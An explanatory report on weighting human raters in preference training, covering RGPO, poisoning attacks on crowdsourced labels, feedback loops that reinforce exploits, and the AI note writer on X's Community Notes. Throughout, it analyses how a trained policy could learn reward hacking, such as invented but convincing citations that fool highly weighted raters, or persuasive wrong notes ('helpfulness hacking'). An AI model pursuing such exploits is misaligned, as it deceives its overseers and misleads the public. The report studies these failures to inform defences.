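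A model of correlated errors would address the double counting directly. Berend and Kontorovich cite studies by Boland and colleagues (1989) and by Berend and Sapir (2007) of voting by experts whose judgements depend on one another. But correlated errors can look like accuracy in the labels. Suppose A, B and C are each 75% accurate on 90% of comparisons, and the other 10% contain an exploit that always fools A and B, while C always answers correctly. Their true accuracies are 67.5%, 67.5% and 77.5%. The labels, however, perfectly fit a model of independent raters with accuracies of about 79%, 79% and 61%, so more labels from these three would not reveal the mistake.

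Larger panels can reveal some correlations, since five raters provide ten pairwise agreement rates and only five accuracies to estimate. But the developer needs enough comparisons labelled by the same raters. In a dataset with 227 raters and four labels on each of 10,461 comparisons, there are 25,651 possible pairs of raters, and the average pair shares only two or three comparisons. The developer would therefore have to group raters in advance, for example by employer or training, and estimate one correlation per group. Even a good estimate is based on past errors, so it won't account for a new exploit that fools raters who used to err separately.

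Gold items, whose answers the developer knows independently, stop raters from confirming one another's mistakes. In the example with 10% exploits, a representative set of gold items would give the true accuracies of 77.5% and 85.5%. The exploit's probability would then be 0.46, and the sound answer would narrowly win. But if only 1% of the comparisons contained an exploit, representative gold items would give raters 4 and 5 an accuracy of 94%, and the exploit's probability would be 0.90. To do better, the developer would have to measure raters separately on that kind of exploit, which requires already knowing about it.

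High accuracy is also hard to measure, because a very reliable rater makes few mistakes to count. Berend and Kontorovich prove a worst-case guarantee for weights estimated from gold items, which are items with known answers. For all five weights on the panel to be within 0.5 of their true values with 95% probability, the guarantee requires about 2,100 gold items for a rater who is 75% accurate and 10,700 for one who is 95% accurate. A standard approximation suggests that several hundred would usually be enough even for the more accurate rater, but many raters label fewer items than that in total.

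For preferences, there may be no independent answer to put in the gold set. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that the usual industry method, checking raters against experts, works poorly for preference data because two careful people can legitimately choose differently. They propose checking raters against their own answers. In their model, a rater either judges a comparison carefully or chooses at random, and a consistency check can catch the random choices. It wouldn't catch a fooled rater, who may well fall for the same exploit twice.

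Treating an expert's answers as gold can also introduce errors caused by the exploit into the gold set. Walter and Irwig, writing about medical tests, mention the temptation to assume that one method, such as a senior clinician's judgement, is free of error. If invented citations fool the expert too, every rater who rejects them will have a lower measured accuracy.

Capping the weights is a much easier precaution. If no rater's estimated accuracy can exceed 0.83, two raters at the cap can't outvote three at 0.75, so the exploit fails on the original panel. The two raters at 0.9 in the earlier example would still correctly overrule the three at 0.6. However, a single outstanding expert could no longer overrule as many novices, and the right cap depends on how accurate the other raters are.

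### Reliability weights in preference training

Developers rarely publish how they weight individual raters, but researchers have begun to apply the Dawid-Skene model to the training of language models. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use it in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). Raters label each comparison as a win for the first response, a win for the second, or a tie. RGPO runs the EM algorithm with a three-by-three table of error rates for each rater. It then uses the most probable true label to choose which response training should favour, and discards comparisons that are probably ties.

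RGPO then weights each remaining comparison for training. It gives every rater a reliability score, the average of the three accuracies in their table, and calculates the share of reliability on each side of the comparison. The comparison's consistency score is s = 1 − H, where H is the entropy of that split (0 for a unanimous panel, 1 for an even split). Its training weight is (tanh(s/λ) + 1)/2, with λ set to 1 in the main experiments.

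The researchers used two datasets of human judgements about helpfulness. MultiPref identifies its 227 raters and has 10,461 comparisons with four labels each. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons but doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated each of the six label positions in the record as a rater. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three existing methods (DPO, SimPO and IPO), using each method both with RGPO and with labels that counted every rater equally. They scored the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model.

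RGPO improved 32 of the 36 scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin, and slightly lowered the other four. Most of the gains were a few points or less. The largest came with SimPO, where RGPO raised Qwen's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after training on MultiPref from 69.07% to 85.36%. On HelpSteer2, RGPO raised Llama's win rate from 12.31% to 25.60%, which was still below the 31.61% it scored before any of this training. After adjusting for answer length, Llama's win rate was higher with RGPO training (40.32%) than before training (30.28%).

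The researchers also tested parts of the method separately, using DPO and Llama on MultiPref:

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters counted equally | 39.51% | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| Same, without labels that raters were unsure of | 38.67% | 36.08% | 45.20% |
| RGPO without the estimated true labels | 38.97% | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| RGPO without the training weights | 40.13% | 37.48% | 45.40% |
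| Full RGPO | 40.74% | 38.30% | 46.60% |

Most of the benefit came from the Dawid-Skene step. The training weights did little alone but added about a point when combined with it. Part of the benefit may come from discarding close comparisons rather than from identifying reliable raters, because the estimated share of ties on MultiPref rose from 12% to 29%. The smaller dataset also explains why RGPO reportedly took 19% less time than DPO to train on Llama, since the number of comparisons fell by almost the same proportion.

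None of this work tests an exploit. The disagreement in both datasets arose naturally, and the researchers added no outputs known to fool certain raters. They attribute the very low reliability scores on MultiPref mainly to raters who had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. In their examples, raters agreed about factual questions and split over creative writing and advice, where the minority may simply have had different tastes. The benchmarks couldn't expose an exploit that also fooled the AI judge. Luo and colleagues added errors on purpose, but they flipped labels instead of choosing outputs that would mislead the same group of raters.

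Huang and colleagues' model has no measure of difficulty, although they write that its reliability scores account for the difficulty of the comparisons, so that raters who happen to get ambiguous ones aren't unfairly penalised. An ambiguous comparison lowers a rater's reliability score less when the algorithm gives no answer a high probability. But a rater who is right about a hard case still loses reliability if the algorithm gives a high probability to the other raters' answer.

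By RGPO's published formulas, if an exploit fooled the best raters in the panel of five, the Dawid-Skene step would choose it as the better response, given estimated accuracies of 0.95 and 0.75 and ignoring ties. The training weight uses accuracies rather than log-odds, so the split would be almost even, with 46% of the reliability on the exploit's side. But at λ = 1 the weight ranges only from 0.5 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous panel. DPO would therefore train the policy towards the exploit at 57% of the strength of a unanimous comparison, whereas labels from a plain majority vote would have trained it towards the sound answer.

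## Whether raters' reliability scores can be gamed

Reliability weighting gives the most influence to the raters with the best records, so a rater who earns a good record and then misuses it has more influence than one equal vote would give. Crowdsourcing researchers, who study how to combine labels from many paid online workers, tested this danger before most developers trained language models on human ratings. Only part of their evidence applies to training a policy, because their attackers were workers who lied in their labels, and a policy doesn't label anything.

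### Dishonest workers with good scores

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, studied the Dawid-Skene model by adding simulated workers under an attacker's control to three real sets of yes-or-no labels. In the worst case they considered, the attacker knew the aggregation method and every honest label. Workers who contradicted everyone else had little effect, because the model gave them very low reliability scores. But dishonest workers could keep a good score and still sway contested items.

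The damage varied widely between datasets. In one, 64 honest workers had judged whether each of 2,134 smiles was a Duchenne smile, the kind that reaches the eyes. Two dishonest workers, about 3% of the total, changed more than 10% of the results when each labelled 250 items. When 27% of workers were dishonest, nearly half the results changed. The same share of dishonest workers changed at most about 30% of the results on pairs of product descriptions and about 2% on tweets. The tweets had 20 honest labels each, which probably helped. But the product pairs had only three each, and a smaller share of their results changed than for the smiles, which had about eight. These figures count every changed result, including any that changed from wrong to right.

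Fang and colleagues found a similar weakness in weighted averages of numerical ratings. One method they attacked takes the total squared distance of all workers' ratings from the combined values, divides it by one worker's own squared distance, and uses the logarithm of the result as that worker's weight. It recalculates the combined values and the weights in turn until they stop changing. The researchers tested the attack on artificial data, on temperature forecasts for 88 American cities, and on 700 texts whose emotion 38 workers had rated from −100 to 100.

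On the emotion ratings, a 10% share of dishonest workers raised the average squared error to 93.69, so the combined rating typically moved by nearly 10 points. Each text under attack had ten honest ratings and one dishonest one. Adding one rating of 100 to ten that average 0 would move an unweighted mean by about 9 points, so the weights seem to have given little protection. With a 20% share, the dishonest workers got higher weights than the honest ones.

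An attacker may not know which aggregation method a platform uses. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, therefore designed attacks for one method and tested them on others, including majority vote and Dawid-Skene. They added five dishonest workers, each labelling half the items, to each of four datasets. The table gives the share of correct results that became wrong.

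| Dataset | Share of labels from dishonest workers | Attack designed for the vote: vote | Same attack: Dawid-Skene | Attack designed for Dawid-Skene: vote | Same attack: Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events in a text | 20% | 38.3% | 0% | 22.0% | 26.7% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 20% | 26.0% | 0.4% | 19.4% | 31.0% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 11% | 11.3% | 0% | 8.6% | 14.1% |
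| Matching products | 45% | 54.5% | 5.8% | 47.3% | 93.5% |

The dishonest workers made up only 3% to 6% of all workers, but they supplied a much larger share of the labels because they were unusually active. On the product pairs, they supplied an average of 2.5 labels per item, compared with three from honest workers.

Dawid-Skene almost completely resisted attacks designed for the vote, but did worse than the vote on all four datasets when the attack took the weighting into account. Chen and colleagues also designed attacks for two other weighting methods. The most damaging of the four attacks overturned 38%, 33%, 16% and 54% of the vote's correct results on the four datasets, in the order of the table, compared with 27%, 72%, 14% and 93% for Dawid-Skene. *RobustFed* (2021) summarises an earlier comparison that was more favourable to weighting. In it, neural networks and probabilistic models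 were generally more robust than other methods to manipulated yes-or-no labels. How much weighting helps may therefore depend on whether the attacker has planned for it.

Testing workers on gold items did not reliably expose the dishonest ones. In tests of ten randomly chosen gold items, Chen and colleagues found that dishonest workers averaged 75% accuracy on the first dataset, compared with 84% for honest workers. The averages for dishonest and honest workers were 74% and 84% on the second dataset, 87% and 80% on the third, and 91% and 79% on the fourth. The gap on the first two datasets is about one answer in ten, which is too small to identify a particular worker.

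### Two defences and the error that remained

Fang and colleagues proposed two defences. The first, the median of weighted averages, works as follows for each item:

1. Sort the workers by the rating they gave the item.
2. Divide them into groups in that order (the researchers used four or five groups).
3. Calculate the weighted average of the ratings within each group.
4. Take the median of the group averages as the combined rating.

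The method then updates each worker's weight from the new combined ratings and repeats the steps until the results settle.

Sorting the ratings first puts the extreme ones in the outer groups, where they have little effect on the median. In the earlier example, eight of the ten raters give an exploit scores from 40 to 75, and two fooled raters give it 100. If the fooled raters each have three times the weight of the others, an ordinary weighted average is 75.7. If the scores are instead sorted into five groups of two, the middle group contains 60 and 65, so the result lies between them whatever the weights are.

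This protection depends on keeping highly weighted raters out of the middle group. If five of the ten raters are fooled and give 100, and the others give 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, the middle group contains a 60 and a 100. With the fooled raters again weighted threefold, the result is 90. The method also removes most of the benefit of weighting, because two excellent experts who see a flaw that the other eight miss can't overrule them.

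The second defence, removal by influence, measures how much the combined ratings would change without each worker. It removes the workers with the most influence, then takes an ordinary weighted average of the remaining workers' ratings. The developer has to know that an attack is under way and how many workers are dishonest, but does not need to know which items they are targeting.

Both defences reduced the error substantially. Removal by influence did better, but Fang and colleagues caution against comparing the two directly because removal by influence starts with more information. Neither was secure against a large share of dishonest workers. On the temperature forecasts, with 30% of workers dishonest, the median of weighted averages still had an error of 14.57, equivalent to nearly 4 degrees.

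Removing the most influential raters would make the panel less accurate when the raters are sincere. On the panel of five, raters 4 and 5 have the most influence because the weights favor their accuracy of 0.95 over the others' 0.75. Removing them would stop the exploit that fools them, but a majority vote of the remaining three would be wrong on 15.6% of ordinary comparisons, up from 1.7% for the full weighted panel.

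### What carries over to a policy

A policy differs from a dishonest worker in that it controls the items rather than the labels, which come from sincere raters. Raters 4 and 5 earned their scores by judging ordinary outputs well, so nobody has to build a false record. In both cases, a score earned on one kind of item gives a rater influence over another kind.

A policy can exploit reliability scores without representing the weighting model or the fact that it has raters. Suppose the reward is the panel's log-odds that an output is good. Changing a rejection into an approval adds 5.89 to the reward if the rater's accuracy is 0.95, and 2.20 if it is 0.75. Training therefore reinforces whatever wins over the more highly weighted rater about 2.7 times as strongly. If the policy occasionally invents a well-formatted citation that impresses raters 4 and 5, reward alone will make such citations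 more common.

The crowdsourcing attackers also protected their scores for later use. Ordinary training gives a policy little reason to do this, because it rewards each output for its own rating, not for how that rating might change raters' weights in a later round. But a policy that answers most prompts well can have the same effect by accident, because susceptible raters then judge many comparisons correctly and keep their high scores.

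A policy can therefore benefit from the weights if highly weighted raters share a weakness, its outputs sometimes trigger that weakness, and the raters' records contain too few such outputs to reveal it. The weights themselves can get worse during training only if the developer also keeps re-estimating them from labels on the policy's outputs.

### How re-estimation strengthens the winning side

Suppose that after each round of training, the developer treats the panel's verdicts as true and measures every rater against them. Suppose also that exploits have grown to 20% of the comparisons and that the ordinary comparisons still measure each rater correctly.

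If the panel accepts the exploits, raters 4 and 5 appear to be right on all of them. Their measured accuracy becomes 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.96. The other three appear to be wrong on all of them, so theirs becomes 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.60. If all five raters start at 0.85 instead, the exploit loses by three votes to two, and re-estimation works in the opposite direction:

| | Fooled raters | Other raters | Probability that the exploit is better |
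|---|---|---|---|
| Panel accepts the exploit: before | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| After re-estimation | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.994 |
| Panel rejects the exploit: before | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| After re-estimation | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.011 |

Re-estimating the raters' reliability scores strengthens whichever side wins the first round. If the other three raters have scores of 0.75, the two fooled raters win that round when their scores are above about 0.84.

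The change from 0.93 to 0.994 nearly doubles the log-odds, from 2.59 to 5.14, so a policy trained on log-odds has a much stronger incentive to produce the exploit. If accepted exploits reach a third of all comparisons, the three unfooled raters' measured accuracy falls to 0.50 and their votes get zero weight. Above a third, their objections count in the exploit's favour.

Treating every verdict as certain exaggerates the first step. The Dawid-Skene model would count each exploit as 93% likely to be the better output, which gives a new probability of 0.987. But the probability still moves in the same direction, and it continues to do so in later rounds. In the earlier calculation with 10% exploits, the algorithm reinforced its own mistake on a fixed set of labels. In training, the policy also responds to the mistake by producing more exploits, which then distort the next estimate.

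Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, observed this kind of lock-in. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a trust value for each rater. A positive trust value means that the rater's choices follow the learned reward, a value near zero means they look random, and a negative value leads the method to reverse them. The method learns the reward and the trust values together, and as with the Dawid-Skene model, flipping the signs of the reward and of every trust value fits the labels equally well.

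The researchers trained reward functions on artificial preferences from four raters, with 200 runs for each mix of raters. When the reward started at zero, the three raters in the majority set its initial direction. Every run learned the correct reward when three raters were reliable and one tended to prefer the worse option, and every run learned the opposite reward when those numbers were reversed. When the reward started with large random values, only 36% of runs with a reliable majority ended correctly, because the first trust values depended on which raters happened to agree with the random start.

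These unreliable raters were easier to identify than fooled raters would be. When Hosseini and colleagues had the fourth rater reverse preferences only some of the time, the method gave that rater a trust value near zero or slightly positive, instead of a negative one. A rater who is wrong only about an exploit would presumably keep a clearly positive value.

### Policies trained with weighted raters

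Hosseini and colleagues then trained policies to control simulated robots. Four simulated raters each judged different pairs of movements, and the policy's current behaviour determined which pairs they saw next. When one rater gave reversed or random answers, TriTrust-PBRL produced strong policies in cases where weighting all four raters equally failed badly.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) compared reliability weighting with a majority vote in three simulated walking and running tasks. Each crowd had 7, 11 or 15 simulated raters, most of whom made mistakes on 15% to 40% of comparisons. The method estimated each rater's weight from how their answers varied with everyone else's, without using any correct answers. In most cases the weighted labels produced better policies than majority labels, especially when some raters were much more accurate than others.

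This is evidence that weighting can help during training when raters differ in overall accuracy. But Chhan and colleagues made their raters err mainly by chance, and more often on close comparisons. The policy therefore could not raise its reward by finding something that a highly weighted rater consistently misjudged. The RGPO experiments on language models used a fixed set of comparisons, so the models' outputs could not affect the raters' scores.

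No published experiment seems to have trained a policy against a reliability-weighted panel in which particular outputs fool particular raters. None seems to have compared the mean, majority vote, trimmed mean, median and reliability weighting under the same training. The feedback loop calculated above is therefore a prediction from the formulas, and its speed in practice is unknown.

### Freezing the weights

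The simplest way to stop the loop is to measure the raters before training and keep their weights fixed. In the first example above, the unfooled raters would keep their influence and the exploit's probability would stay at 0.93 instead of rising to 0.994, but the exploit would still win. Fixing the weights also prevents useful corrections. In the second example, the exploit's probability would stay at 0.15, although re-estimation would have reduced it to 0.011.

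Fixed weights can also become outdated as the policy changes. In their analysis of AI judges, Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on how much quality is lost by choosing the highest-scoring of several outputs. The limit holds for any fixed weights. It also holds when each new output depends on earlier scores, but only if the panel's errors on that output still average zero and are no more spread out than before. Once a policy has learned an exploit, the panel tends to overrate its outputs, so the errors no longer average zero.

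Unequal weights do more harm when the raters with the most weight tend to make the same errors. Suppose five raters make errors of the same typical size, raters 4 and 5 always make the same error, and the rest err independently. If raters 4 and 5 get log-odds weights based on an accuracy of 0.95, and the rest get weights based on 0.75, Afrin and Shihab's limit on lost quality is 27% higher than with equal weights.

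### Gold items that resemble current outputs

Gold items can break the loop when a developer re-estimates the weights, but they need to resemble what the policy now produces. If 20% of the gold items contain the exploit and are labeled correctly, the fooled raters' measured accuracy falls to 0.76, the others' rises to 0.80, and the exploit's probability drops from 0.93 to 0.14.

With these raters, the panel's verdict changes only when exploits make up more than about 9% of the gold items. A developer may therefore need to give a suspicious kind of output a larger share of the gold items than it has in the policy's outputs, but this also lowers the fooled raters' weights on the ordinary outputs that they judge well.

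The developer should also keep old exploits in the gold set. If the new weights succeed, the policy will stop producing the exploit, and a gold set drawn only from current outputs will no longer contain it. The fooled raters' scores will then return to 0.95 and the others' to 0.75, and the weighted ratings would favor the exploit again.

A related method updates the model that scores the outputs. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that operate software through its visual interface, describes WebRL, which trains its reward model on the current policy's behaviour. This reduces the mismatch between the two that the policy can exploit, but according to the survey, keeping AI judges robust under sustained training is still an open problem.

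Mistakes in the gold answers can mislead the developer too. Afrin and Shihab prove that random noise in a single outside measure of quality looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. The developer can remove this effect by using two measures whose errors are independent. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining measures of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, because two similar language models might make the same mistakes.

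### Hiding the panel from the policy

Random, hidden panels can also stop the loop, though they don't remove the exploit. Suppose an exploit fools 20% of a large pool of raters, who happen to have an accuracy of 0.95, while the rest have an accuracy of 0.75. Under reliability weighting, the exploit succeeds on any panel of five with at least two fooled members, which is 26% of panels, compared with 6% under a majority vote.

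If the policy has no information about who will judge an output, it also uses the exploit on panels that reject it, and those verdicts count against the fooled raters. When exploits make up 20% of comparisons, the fooled raters' measured accuracy falls to 0.88 and the others' rises to 0.76. On a panel with two fooled members, the estimated probability that the exploit is the better output is then only about 0.6. The exploit still wins there, so the scores stay at these values and it keeps winning on 26% of panels.

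If the policy knew which raters were on each panel, it could use the exploit only where it would win. The fooled raters would then never be marked wrong for being fooled, so their measured accuracy would rise to 0.98, while the other raters' would fall to 0.61. With those scores, one fooled rater would be enough to decide a panel's verdict, and the exploit could win on 67% of panels.

A policy may infer which raters will judge its answer even if nobody names them. For example, if a developer always sends legal questions to the same few lawyers, the topic of the prompt reveals who will judge the answer. Mixing in raters from outside that group would make the panel harder to predict, but some of them would know less about the law.

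## Community Notes and the AI writer trained on its raters

The schemes considered so far weight raters by how often they agree with the panel. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, also considers which raters usually agree with each other. Volunteers write short, sourced notes on posts they consider misleading, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm uses the ratings to decide which notes the public sees. By June 2026, about half of the displayed notes came from one AI system, which its developers had partly trained on what earlier raters found helpful. This system is a rare public example of a policy that learns from a large, weighted panel of real people.

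### How X scores a note

Raters can call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the algorithm counts these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. As Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, explain, it models rater u's rating of note n as μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ, where:

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful
- iᵤ is the rater's leniency
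- iₙ is the note's helpfulness
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash

The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, without data on the raters' politics. It minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values, equal to 0.15 times the squares of μ, leniency and helpfulness plus 0.03 times the squares of the viewpoints. Li and Bakker (2026) point out in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the viewpoint number still closely follows political leaning in practice, with negative values on the left and positive ones on the right.

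Under the basic rule, X displays a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5. This is a form of bridging, which gives more weight to approval from raters who usually disagree with each other.

### Three notes with eight approvals out of ten

Suppose μ is 0.17, the value Truong and colleagues took from X's real data. Every rater has a leniency of zero, and a viewpoint of +1 on the right or −1 on the left. Three notes each get eight ratings of "helpful" and two of "not helpful":

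| Who rated the note | Average rating | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight on the right approve, two on the left reject | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.50 | No |
| Ten on the right, of whom eight approve | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.52 | No |
| Five on each side, of whom four approve | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.00 | Yes |

All three notes have the same mean and would win a majority vote. For the first note, the two scores predict ratings of 0.99 from the right and −0.01 from the left, almost exactly matching the actual ratings. A higher helpfulness score would have raised the prediction for both sides, so it would have fitted the left's rejections badly. When both sides rate a note, its helpfulness score ends up close to the average of the two sides' average ratings, minus 0.17, so it hardly matters that the right supplied four times as many raters.

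The second note has no raters on the left, so its ratings can't show whether raters on the right approved because the note was good or because it suited them. The penalties therefore determine how the extra approval is divided between helpfulness and viewpoint. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the fit with the lowest total penalty attributes five-sixths of the extra approval to viewpoint.

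Viewpoint would have raised one side's ratings and lowered the other's, so it can't explain the third note's approval. The algorithm therefore treats the approval as a sign of helpfulness. The note may well be accurate, but a false note would get the same ratings and the same score if its well-formatted, invented citations impressed four people on each side.

Bridging therefore protects against an exploit when one political side is more susceptible to it than the other. Suppose a note fools 40% of contributors, and those who see through it often don't rate it, which makes fooled contributors three times as likely to rate. Two-thirds of the ratings will then be approvals. If the left and right are equally large and all the fooled contributors are on the right, 92% of raters on the right approve and none on the left do. The note's helpfulness score is 0.29, and X doesn't display the note. If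 the fooled contributors are split evenly between the two sides, two-thirds of the raters on each side approve, the score is 0.50, and X displays the note.

The exploit depends on contributors who find the note unhelpful not rating it. If everyone had rated the note, its helpfulness would have been only 0.23, even with the fooled contributors spread evenly. But Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who help run the programme, point out in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that contributors are free not to rate notes they find unhelpful.

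The single viewpoint number also limits what the algorithm can recognise as one-sided. A note with a plausible medical error might please people without medical training on both the left and the right, while doctors on both sides reject it. That division wouldn't match the one the algorithm measures. Truong and colleagues make a similar point about differences of race, gender, age and social class.

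### The filter on raters

X also removes some raters from the calculation. After a first round of scoring, the algorithm compares each rater's ratings with the notes' outcomes. If fewer than two-thirds match, it discards all of that rater's ratings and scores the notes again.

According to an earlier version of the Community Notes documentation, the system gives more weight to contributors who are good at identifying which notes people with different views will find helpful. To prevent raters from building up a good record by copying verdicts, the system normally counts a rating towards a rater's own score only if the rater gave it before the note first received a verdict. Later ratings still affect the note.

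This filter weights raters by reliability without using gold items, so the feedback loop in estimated weights described earlier can occur here too. Rejecting one false note that X then displays would barely affect a rater with a long record, but repeatedly rejecting such notes could push some of the most careful raters towards the two-thirds limit.

### Simulated raters who reject good notes

Truong and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial ratings, because nobody knows the true helpfulness of real notes or the motives of real raters. They gave each simulated rater a leniency and a viewpoint, and each note a helpfulness and a viewpoint, then generated ratings from the algorithm's own formula plus some randomness. They ran X's open-source code on these ratings to see how well it recovered the true values. A typical dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.84 million ratings. The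 number of ratings per note and per rater matched X's data, as did the mix of ratings (about 60% helpful, 37% not helpful and 3% somewhat helpful).

The algorithm did very well in an easy test with 2,000 raters who each rated all 2,000 notes. It left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished, and 7.0% of the notes it published were unhelpful. It did much worse with realistic data, in which raters had rated fewer than 1% of the possible pairs of rater and note. Even when all the raters were honest and unpolarised, it left about 40% of helpful notes unpublished. (Truong and colleagues give their baseline as 30% to 40% in one place and above 40% in another.) It left more than 80% unpublished when raters differed greatly in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, nearly 80% of those it published were unhelpful.

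The researchers then added "bad raters", who rated unhelpful notes honestly but reversed their ratings of helpful ones. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm stopped publishing helpful notes altogether. The filter removed most of the bad raters when there were fewer of them, but failed to detect them at about 12%. Truong and colleagues explain that the bad raters had by then shifted the consensus used to assess every rater.

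In a second version, the bad raters coordinated to attack only one side's helpful notes. In an unpolarised population, it took about 20% of raters to suppress all of those notes, and the other side's notes were unaffected. Suppressing 90% of them took between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how polarised the raters were and whether they preferred to rate their own side's notes.

The filter may not be the whole explanation, because switching it off made little difference to the results. A plain average wouldn't collapse this way, since a note that 12% of raters reject and everyone else approves still averages 0.88. The algorithm's single viewpoint number may come to describe the split between honest and bad raters. A good note would then look like one that appeals to only one camp, and the algorithm would hold it back as partisan. This would fit the researchers' finding that viewpoint estimates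 also became less accurate, but they didn't test this explanation.

If that is right, bridging gives any consistent bloc of raters something close to a veto. The veto could also stop an exploit if the same raters recognized it every time and their disagreement with the others was strong enough to show up as a viewpoint. On X, though, the disagreement that shows up as a viewpoint is probably already political.

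At the point of collapse in these simulations, all the published notes were unhelpful, but the algorithm was publishing almost the same share of all unhelpful notes as before. The simulations are therefore not evidence that a small group can get false notes published. Suppose 30 of 100 notes are helpful, and the algorithm publishes 18 of those and 7 of the other 70. Unhelpful notes make up 28% of what it publishes. If an attack then suppresses the 18 helpful notes, that figure rises to 100%, although the same 7 unhelpful notes are published.

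Truong and colleagues didn't simulate exploits, which work the other way round by winning approval for bad notes. They would have to extend their method to do so, because it treats a note's true helpfulness as a number that raises its ratings from everyone. A false note that persuaded people on both sides would therefore count as truly helpful.

It is also unclear how hard the simulated attack would be in practice. Truong and colleagues' data had about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be about 138,000 accounts, although fewer could be enough if they were very active. X also has protections that the simulations left out. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), a paper from a few months earlier, Li, De and colleagues, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, report that Community Notes systems already use measures such as checking that each account belongs to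 a different person, limiting any one account's influence, and detecting accounts that coordinate. These measures would help against organised liars, but not against sincere raters who are fooled. Miller and colleagues' 2026 paper doesn't discuss the simulations.

### An AI writer that learns from raters

X opened note writing to AI in September 2025. Anyone can build an AI writer that reads a feed of posts that users have flagged and proposes notes, but only people can rate the notes. Soon afterwards, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers the period up to March 2026, counts 27 enrolled AI accounts.

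The largest AI writer is the Community Writer, built by SpaceXAI, the company that runs Community Notes and develops the Grok models. Miller and colleagues describe how it worked in June 2026:

1. A model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note, and the system drops many of the others. On the largest feed, it keeps 17% of posts.
2. Two versions of Grok research each remaining post on the web and on X. One, Grok 4.20, follows a detailed prompt. The other, CN Grok, has had extra training on what people previously found helpful. Each writes up to three drafts, or declines if the post doesn't need a note.
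3. A small model trained on past ratings picks the best draft from each version.
4. Other models reject weak drafts. One, also trained on Community Notes data, predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. Another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. A third compares screenshots of the sources with any image or video in the post.
5. After submitting a note, the system checks its ratings every minute and deletes the note if it looks unlikely to succeed. It can do this after only three ratings if the prediction is confident enough.

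Predicted approval shapes nearly every step, and the system filters heavily before raters see anything. On the largest feed, it drafted notes for 76,787 posts in four weeks and submitted notes for 8,981 of them. X displayed notes on 946 of those.

The deletion model also takes bridging into account. It receives separate counts of the ratings from left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning contributors, along with the reasons they gave, so it can distinguish a note that both sides dislike from one that only one side likes. The system can also write a revised note one hour and three hours later, although it submitted only about 4% of the revisions it drafted.

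X also rewards all AI writers for approval. It calculates each writer's hit rate by subtracting the notes with a "not helpful" verdict from the number displayed and dividing by the total. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. Even if no writer were trained on ratings, this rule would let the writers whose notes raters like best submit the most.

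The Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of the displayed ones, while using 22% of all ratings. Its notes were therefore about one and a half times as likely to be displayed as other writers' notes. For each rating used, it produced nearly four times as many displayed notes as all other writers combined. Its notes were also early and received 55% of all views of displayed notes.

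On average, each of the Community Writer's notes got only about 40% as many ratings as other notes, partly because it deleted many of them early. Early deletion saves ratings and removes notes that the first raters dislike, including false ones that they recognize as false, but it doesn't remove false notes that the first raters like. A note generally needs at least ten ratings to be displayed. That is a larger panel than most developers can afford, but those raters chose to rate the note.

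### Why approval can't settle the question

Li, De and colleagues foresaw the problem before X accepted its first AI writer. They proposed training such writers with Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, in which a reward model would predict how various kinds of user would rate a note. The system would calculate the note's expected helpfulness score from those predictions and use it as the reward. Miller and colleagues don't describe CN Grok's training in enough detail to show how closely it follows this proposal.

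With the numbers used earlier, winning over another 10% of raters on each side would raise this reward by 0.10, but doing so on only one side would raise it by 0.05. So training would favour whatever appeals to both sides. That presumably includes accuracy, but it probably also includes a neutral tone and a respectable list of sources, whether or not the sources support the claim.

In the proposal, Li, De and colleagues warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model trained on ratings learns to write persuasive, apparently neutral notes that are wrong. They expected the risk to grow as models got better at assembling evidence for almost any claim. They also worried that AI notes would converge on a bland, inoffensive style, and that a large volume of notes would leave raters with less time for each. Three of those colleagues, Brad Miller, Jay Baxter and Keith Coleman, later co-wrote the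 paper on the Community Writer.

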